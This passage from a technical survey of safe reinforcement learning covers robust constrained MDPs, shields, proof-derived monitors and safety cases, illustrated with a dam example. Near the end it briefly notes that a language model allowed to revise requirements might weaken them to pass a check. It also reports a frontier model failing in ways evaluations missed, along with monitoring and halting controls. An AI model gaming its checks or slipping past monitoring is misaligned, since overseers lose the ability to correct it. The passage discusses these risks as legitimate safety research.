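Yang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *From Dual Tracking to Clipping*, define robust Pareto dominance by comparing each objective's worst case separately. Their two algorithms are for general optimisation problems, not sequential decisions. The data needed for an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε⁸ for the first algorithm and 1/ε⁴ for the second, so halving the error takes 256 and 16 times as much data, respectively. Both algorithms look for points where no small change improves every objective, but these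 points may not be on the Pareto front.

### Why robust constraints are hard to optimise

The goal in a robust constrained MDP is to maximise worst-case reward while keeping each worst-case cost within its limit. Linear programming can solve the problem when there are only constraints, and value iteration can when there is only sa-rectangular uncertainty. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues explain in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) that neither method works when uncertainty and constraints occur together.

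Lagrangian training can fail too. If a dry year is the worst case for power and a wet year is the worst case for floods, training pushes the policy toward both a fuller lake and an emptier one. The two gradients can cancel out at a policy that is far from the best. Kitamura and colleagues prove that this can happen with only two possible environments, and that with γ = 0.9, the gap from the best policy can be at least 17% of the largest possible total cost.

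To avoid adding the gradients, the paper proposed setting a target for the objective and improving the policy on whichever requirement was furthest from being met. Repeating this with different targets was supposed to produce a near-optimal policy. However, the paper now begins with an erratum that withdraws its main result because one step of the proof is false. The erratum also reports a 2026 proof that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, even with sa-rectangular uncertainty.

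Other work adds assumptions about the problem. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) assumes that the best weights give the exact constrained optimum. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) drops this assumption but assumes that an algorithm can compute worst-case values. Given the hardness result, no method is likely to be both fast and near-optimal on every problem.

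Checking a policy is much easier than finding the best one. If a fixed policy depends only on the current state and the uncertainty is sa-rectangular, finding its worst case within the bounds means solving an ordinary MDP. An engineer can therefore efficiently compute the worst-case flood probability of a proposed dam policy, even if they cannot show that no better safe policy exists.

### A shield for uncertain probabilities

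An ordinary probabilistic shield assumes the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that works for every set of probabilities in a robust MDP. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to its safety limit. At each step, it proposes an action and a new budget for each possible next state. The shield permits the proposal if the average new budget is no larger than the current one under the worst-case probabilities. An unsafe state, such as a flooded valley, always has a budget of 1, and every other state must receive at least the lowest risk the agent can still guarantee from there.

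Suppose the probability of a flood over two seasons must not exceed 0.05, and B's flood probability per season lies between 0.02 and 0.04. If the agent runs B first, the probability of a flood in that season is at most 0.04. If the first season is dry, the flood probability in the second can be at most about 0.0104, because 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104 ≈ 0.05. The agent can therefore run B with probability 0.26 in the second season and C otherwise.

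Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe and that the agent always has a permitted choice. Their optimality theorem shows that if the designer calculates the lowest achievable risks exactly, then for any safe policy, the shield permits a policy with at least the same return. If the calculation is approximate, the theorem bounds the loss. The theorem also assumes that the simplified history available to the shield determines the full history.

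This is consistent with the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can always be both safe and fully permissive, because the agent now has to reveal how it plans to divide its risk. In the earlier example with two electricity prices, the agent can assign a budget of 0.10 to the high price and zero to the low price, or the reverse. It cannot assign 0.10 to both, because the average would exceed 0.05. If the high price could have any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent could assign it a budget of at most 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083.

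The uncertainty set can come from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample each action repeatedly and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability, dividing the permitted error probability among the transitions. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the shield keeps the agent safe during and after training. Because sampling can't prove that an unobserved transition is impossible, the designer must also know which transitions can occur, or the smallest probability a possible transition can have.

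The experiments covered media streaming, a grid world with bombs and PAC-MAN, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. A conventional shield based on the average of the samples often broke its safety requirement when data were limited. The robust shields met their safety requirements but earned lower rewards. With more data, their rewards approached those of a shield with exact probabilities. In one version of PAC-MAN, the smallest data sets left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the requirement.

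Each test used 15 episodes and three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would only show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 6.4%, so the safety claim depends mainly on the theorem. The researchers also collected their samples in a simulator, where violations cause no harm.

### Ignorance shrinks, but change does not

An interval can represent a probability that is fixed but unknown, or one that changes. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) addresses the first case and describes sets built from several learned models to capture uncertainty from limited data. *DR-SAC* (2025) addresses the second, allowing the environment to differ between training and use.

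The table shows the difference for B, assuming that all the recorded seasons were ordinary and 2% of them had floods. The middle column gives the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, and the last column allows for storms that double the flood probability.

| Recorded seasons | Ordinary seasons only | Including possible storms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002–0.070 | 0.002–0.141 |
| 1,000 | 0.012–0.031 | 0.012–0.061 |
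| 10,000 | 0.017–0.023 | 0.017–0.046 |
| Unlimited | 0.02 | 0.02–0.04 |

If a limit of 0.05 must hold in storms, 1,000 seasons of data are too few to certify B, but 10,000 are enough. However, no amount of data on ordinary seasons can bring the upper end below 0.04.

Mixing the two kinds of season in the data can create false confidence. If one season in ten is stormy and the records do not identify which, B's average flood probability is 0.022. With enough data, the interval narrows around 0.022 and excludes 0.04, the correct probability for a stormy season. A shield based on this interval could still keep the average risk within its limit, but it would not protect the valley in a season that the operator knows is stormy.

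Somebody has to choose the size of the set of possible changes. Herremans and colleagues postpone this choice until after training. Their agent plans ahead in a learned model and shifts each predicted state, within a chosen radius, towards a worse outcome. This made simulated robots more robust to changes in properties such as mass and friction, although too large a radius hurt performance. They acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee.

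The shape of the set also matters. *DR-SAC* allows every distribution within a chosen Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the original. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A maximum divergence of 0.008 lets B's flood probability double to 0.04 but lets A's rise only from 0.10 to 0.14. If the limit on flood probability is 0.05, the operator could run A in 10% of seasons and B in the rest. In the storm, where A's flood probability is 0.20, this policy's flood probability would be 0.056, which exceeds the limit.

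A radius of about 0.044 covers a doubling of A's flood probability but also lets B's rise to 0.074. The best policy then mixes B and C and produces 4.7 units, compared with 6.25 for an operator who models the storm correctly. No radius allows C to flood, because C's original flood probability is zero and any increase makes the KL divergence infinite.

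## What helps when an event lies outside the model?

A safety proof shows that a policy is safe in every environment that fits the model. Robust methods protect the valley from storms because the uncertainty set includes storms. If the model assumes that the dam's gates always work, the proof does not apply when a tree trunk blocks one.

A better proof cannot remove this limit. As with the two valleys whose records looked alike, data collected before next Tuesday cannot distinguish a sound dam from one that behaves identically until then and floods the valley that day whatever the operator does. To prove anything about Tuesday, the operator has to assume something about what can go wrong.

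These assumptions can be much weaker than a complete model. An engineer may be able to prove that a monitor detects a deviation of a given size within a given time, or that a fallback policy prevents a flood if it takes over early enough. Other results bound how quickly performance recovers once the agent starts relearning.

### A blocked gate, step by step

In the earlier spring-melt example, the dam overflows when the lake rises above level 10, and fully open gates release 1 unit of water a day. Suppose the lake is at level 5 and 1 unit also flows in on an ordinary day. Debris then halves the outflow, so the lake rises by 0.5 units a day while the gate sensor still reads "open".

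A monitor can compare the lake's daily rise with the rise the model predicts from the estimated inflow. If the inflow estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.25 units, the two will differ even when the gate works. The operator therefore sets a threshold, and the alarm sounds when the actual rise exceeds the predicted rise by more than that threshold.

The fallback is an emergency spillway that takes two days to open. If the gate became completely blocked in the meantime, the lake would rise another 2 units, so the operator must start opening the spillway by level 8. The lake reaches that level after six days. The table assumes the errors are normally distributed and independent from day to day.

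| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the blockage | Probability of no alarm within six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 days | 2 days | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 2 years | 6 days | 0.35 |
| 1 | 86 years | 44 days | 0.87 |

The lowest threshold usually gives the alarm in time, but it also causes about eight false alarms a year, each of which opens the spillway and wastes water that could have driven the turbines. Averaging over three days improves the trade-off. With a threshold of 0.4 on the average, there is about one false alarm every three years and the probability of missing the deadline is at most 0.24, both better than in the middle row.

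Smaller faults leave more time to respond but are harder to detect. If debris reduces the outflow by only 0.1 units, the lake takes 30 days to reach level 8. A daily monitor with a threshold of 0.5 still has an 18% chance of missing the blockage in that time.

The operator can add a simpler rule that opens the spillway whenever the lake reaches level 8. It does not depend on why the lake rose, so it works for many faults that nobody thought of. Its only assumptions are that the level gauge is right, the spillway opens on time and the lake rises by at most 1 unit a day. A landslide that raised the lake by 3 units at once would break the last assumption.

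The spring melt would too, when 3 units flow in each day. With a fully blocked gate, the lake could rise by 6 units while the spillway opens, so the operator would have to start opening it at level 4. An alarm at level 8 would be too late, however quickly the operator responded. The fallback therefore needs its own guarantee from the state in which it takes over. Heck and colleagues compute the lowest accident probability that any policy can achieve from each state, which is the best a fallback could do there. For a blocked gate, this calculation would need a model of the damaged dam.

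If a blockage occurs, the flood probability is at most the probability of a late alarm plus the probability that the fallback fails after a timely one. With the lowest threshold and a spillway that fails 1% of the time, this gives about 0.016 + 0.01 = 0.026. If gates block in at most one season in ten, blockages add at most 0.0026 to a season's flood probability. An operator with no estimate of how often gates block can rely only on the 0.026, which bounds the flood risk when a blockage occurs but not the dam's overall flood risk.

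### Monitors that come from the proof

An engineer who writes a monitor by hand may check the wrong things. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) derives monitors from the safety proof instead. Each model contains equations for how the environment changes, a program that lists the permitted actions, a safety requirement, and a proof that the program meets it. A tool called ModelPlex turns these into two checks. One tests whether the proof permits an action, and the other tests whether what happened next is consistent with the model.

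The agent starts with several models instead of one. It takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and it discards any model that an observation contradicts. Suppose the three-day melt is approaching at a dam without a spillway, and the engineer has written models for a working gate, a half-blocked gate and a fully blocked gate. The lake must start the melt no higher than level 4 if the gate works, level 2.5 if it is half blocked and level 1 if it is fully blocked. The agent therefore keeps the lake at or below level 1 until it has seen water flow through the gate. It can then discard the models that predicted less flow than it saw.

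Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the agent visits is safe if one of the initial models is accurate. They also describe a version in which the agent must sometimes take safe actions that help tell the models apart, such as opening the gate briefly before the melt. If such an action exists in every state for every wrong model, the agent eventually discards all the wrong ones with probability 1.

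An engineer can produce the initial set by applying standard changes to a verified model, such as adding a disturbance or making a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Each change also updates the proof, so the engineer does not have to start again.

In a simulated cruise-control task, an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration. The method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method over 1,000 training episodes. However, the unknown factor stayed constant within each episode, and the researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, a step the proof does not cover.

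The theorem does not help if the gate becomes blocked after the agent has discarded the models of a blocked gate, because the basic algorithm never restores them. New observations then contradict the last remaining model too, leaving the list empty. With no models left, every action is trivially "safe under all remaining models", so the algorithm as written permits every action. An empty list should instead trigger an alarm and a fallback. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has the same gap and needs the same remedy.

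Noisy sensors cause another problem, since a single bad reading can make the agent discard the correct model.

### Shields that loosen as the agent learns

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) allows for noisy measurements. An expert writes one safety proof that contains unknown quantities, such as how much water the gate releases. The shield starts with cautious bounds on these quantities and permits more actions as measurements tighten the bounds.

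Each new bound has a small probability of being wrong, and the shield deducts this probability from a fixed safety budget. Suppose the agent measures the gate's outflow with a standard deviation of 0.25 units and accepts a one-in-a-million probability that a bound is wrong. A single measurement has a margin of error of about 1.19 units, so a reading of 1 unit cannot show that any water flows. If 100 independent measurements average 1 unit, the margin shrinks to 0.12, and the shield can assume an outflow of at least 0.88. At the dam without a spillway, this raises the highest permitted level before the melt from 1 to about 3.6.

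The agent must choose which measurements to combine without seeing their values. Otherwise it could take 100 readings, keep only the most favourable one and get a bound that is far too optimistic. For a similar reason, the shield never reuses a measurement at a later step.

The main theorem guarantees that, with a budget of ε, the entire run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, however long it lasts. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing but remain in force. The expert also has to prove that every state the shield allows has at least one permitted action, so that the fallback always has an action available.

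Feng and colleagues tested the shields on simulated trains, a robot crossing a river at night, and an aircraft that must avoid an intruder. The non-adaptive shield in the table uses only the initial bounds.

| Task | Return without a shield | With an adaptive shield | With a non-adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a fixed hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
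| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash, and the adaptive one recovered much of the performance lost with the non-adaptive one. Each result averages only three training runs, so the argument for safety depends on the theorem. Writing these shields takes expertise, but 27 of the 32 proof steps needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

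The theorem assumes that the expert's equations allow everything the environment can do and that the measurement errors have the stated distribution. It also assumes that the unknown quantities are fixed. If the gate becomes half blocked after the shield has established an outflow of 0.88, the shield keeps the old bound because bounds can only tighten. A lake that starts the melt at the permitted level of 3.6 would then rise to 11.1 and overflow.

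The shield for trains on varied tracks shows how to handle gradual change. It uses a limit on how fast the slope can vary along the track to loosen its estimate of the slope as the train moves away from the last measurement. An engineer could loosen a bound over time in the same way. If silt reduces the outflow by at most 0.001 units a day, a bound of 0.88 would fall to 0.78 after 100 days without new measurements. This would account for silt, but not for a tree trunk that suddenly blocks the outflow.

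### Relearning after the alarm

Once the fallback has taken over, the agent can discard its old data and learn again. Suppose an algorithm's total loss over T episodes, compared with the best safe policy, is at most c√T when the environment does not change. If changes in the environment divide the T episodes into k equally long periods, and the agent restarts immediately after each change, the total loss is at most k × c√(T/k) = c√(kT). With four periods, the bound on the average loss per episode is therefore double the bound for an unchanging environment.

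This guarantees recovery at a bounded rate, but the rate may be too slow to help. CSTRL, which mixes an untested policy with a known safe one, needed about 1,000 seasons of A to bring the upper bound on A's flood probability down to 0.20. If the river changed every 50 years, the agent would keep starting again before it had learned anything useful.

Restarting safely also requires a safe policy for the new conditions. Suppose the blocked gate raises B's flood probability from 0.02 to 0.04. Under a limit of 0.05, CSTRL could run A in about 1% of seasons at first, compared with 3.1% before the blockage. If B's flood probability rose above 0.05, B could no longer serve as the safe policy.

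An agent that already has a suitable policy can recover much faster. Multi-objective methods seem promising because they learn many policies, one of which may suit the new conditions.

### Do learned trade-offs carry over to new environments?

*On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) tested eight multi-objective algorithms, including the Pareto Conditioned Network, in six simulated domains. Each domain's settings, such as friction or body mass, changed after every training episode. Each algorithm was trained five times per domain, although some could not run in every domain.

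The score is the hypervolume of the learned front divided by that of the best known front for the same environment. A score of 1 would mean a single agent covers the trade-offs as well as specialists trained for that environment alone do. The table gives the best algorithm's average over the middle half of the results.

| Domain | Best algorithm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | GPI-LS | 0.66 |
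| Hopping on one leg | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.56 |
| Controlling a humanoid | MORL/D SB | 0.41 |
| Crossing a grid with lava | MORL/D SB | 0.37 |
| Running like a cheetah | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | GPI-LS | 0.07 |

Even the best agents fell well short of the specialists. Where possible, the researchers tested the agents at the edges of the ranges used in training, so many of the test environments were not entirely new. On a Super Mario stage left out of training, the agents scored close to zero, although the stage looked like ones they had already seen. In one of the lava grids, the specialist took the best routes while the generalist wandered at random.

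These scores do not measure safety. In the reservoir example, an agent that could run only B would score about 0.96 against the front of fixed settings. An agent that could run only A and C would score zero, because each is the worst setting on the front for one objective. Yet the second agent could avoid every flood by running C.

The benchmark also gives evidence for learning many policies. On the hopping robot, several multi-objective agents did much better than a single-objective agent on that agent's own reward. The single-objective agent had only one way of moving for every floor. When the floor was slippery, the best policy put more weight on keeping the body upright, even though the reward was mainly for moving forward.

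However, the researchers found the best policy by trying many in each environment. The comparison is fair because they gave the single-objective agent the same number of attempts, but an operator with a blocked gate cannot try A to see whether it is still a good choice. The front may contain the right policy without giving the operator a safe way to identify it.

### Verifying a model while it changes

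*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents keep checking and correcting their model of the world as they learn. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own. Several parts of this approach already exist, but nobody has yet shown that they work together.

Part of the answer is to derive rewards from logical requirements, and existing work shows that agents can learn some discounted requirements from finite data. Another part is to check each policy update before accepting it. Delgrange cites recent theorems on safe policy improvement with deep learning, but notes that no practical algorithm yet uses the learned model to choose actions in this way.

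The agenda also calls for error bounds that change as the agent moves into unfamiliar territory. The error bounds for existing latent models are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays the same. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that discovers a shortcut through a warehouse. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data do not include the forklifts there. A verifier could mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

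Withholding a certificate looks more achievable than certifying rare states, for which the bounds discussed earlier were too weak to be useful, because the verifier only needs to detect that data are scarce. But if the encoder maps the shortcut to the same latent state as a familiar corridor, the data will not look scarce.

The most ambitious part of Delgrange's proposal deals with events outside the model, such as a blocked corridor in a warehouse. A language model would revise the task description and write a new model of the warehouse as a program. A model checker would look for errors, the language model would correct them, and the robot would use the corrected program to plan another route. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that errors may grow as the descriptions drift.

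Model checking shows whether a policy is safe in the program, but not whether the program describes the warehouse correctly. If a language model wrote that a gate was half blocked when it was fully blocked, the checker could correctly prove, for that program, that the lake may start the melt at level 2.5. The real lake would then rise by 9 units and overflow.

Letting the language model revise the requirements is also risky, because weakening a requirement may be the easiest way to pass a check. A safer design would let the language model change the route or the model of the environment, but not the limit on collisions. The revised environment model would still need testing against fresh observations, and a fallback would have to keep the robot safe in the meantime.

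### Safety arguments for language-model agents

Frontier language-model agents may work for hours with software and people that nobody can model completely, so researchers have proposed safety cases for them instead of proofs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A proof guarantees its conclusion if its assumptions are true, whereas a safety case must also support those assumptions with evidence such as tests and expert judgement. New evidence can therefore overturn a safety case even if its logic is sound. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes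 how a model in limited internal use failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited access. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company now halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This does not limit how long a problem can last before an alert, and halting an agent does not undo what it has already done.
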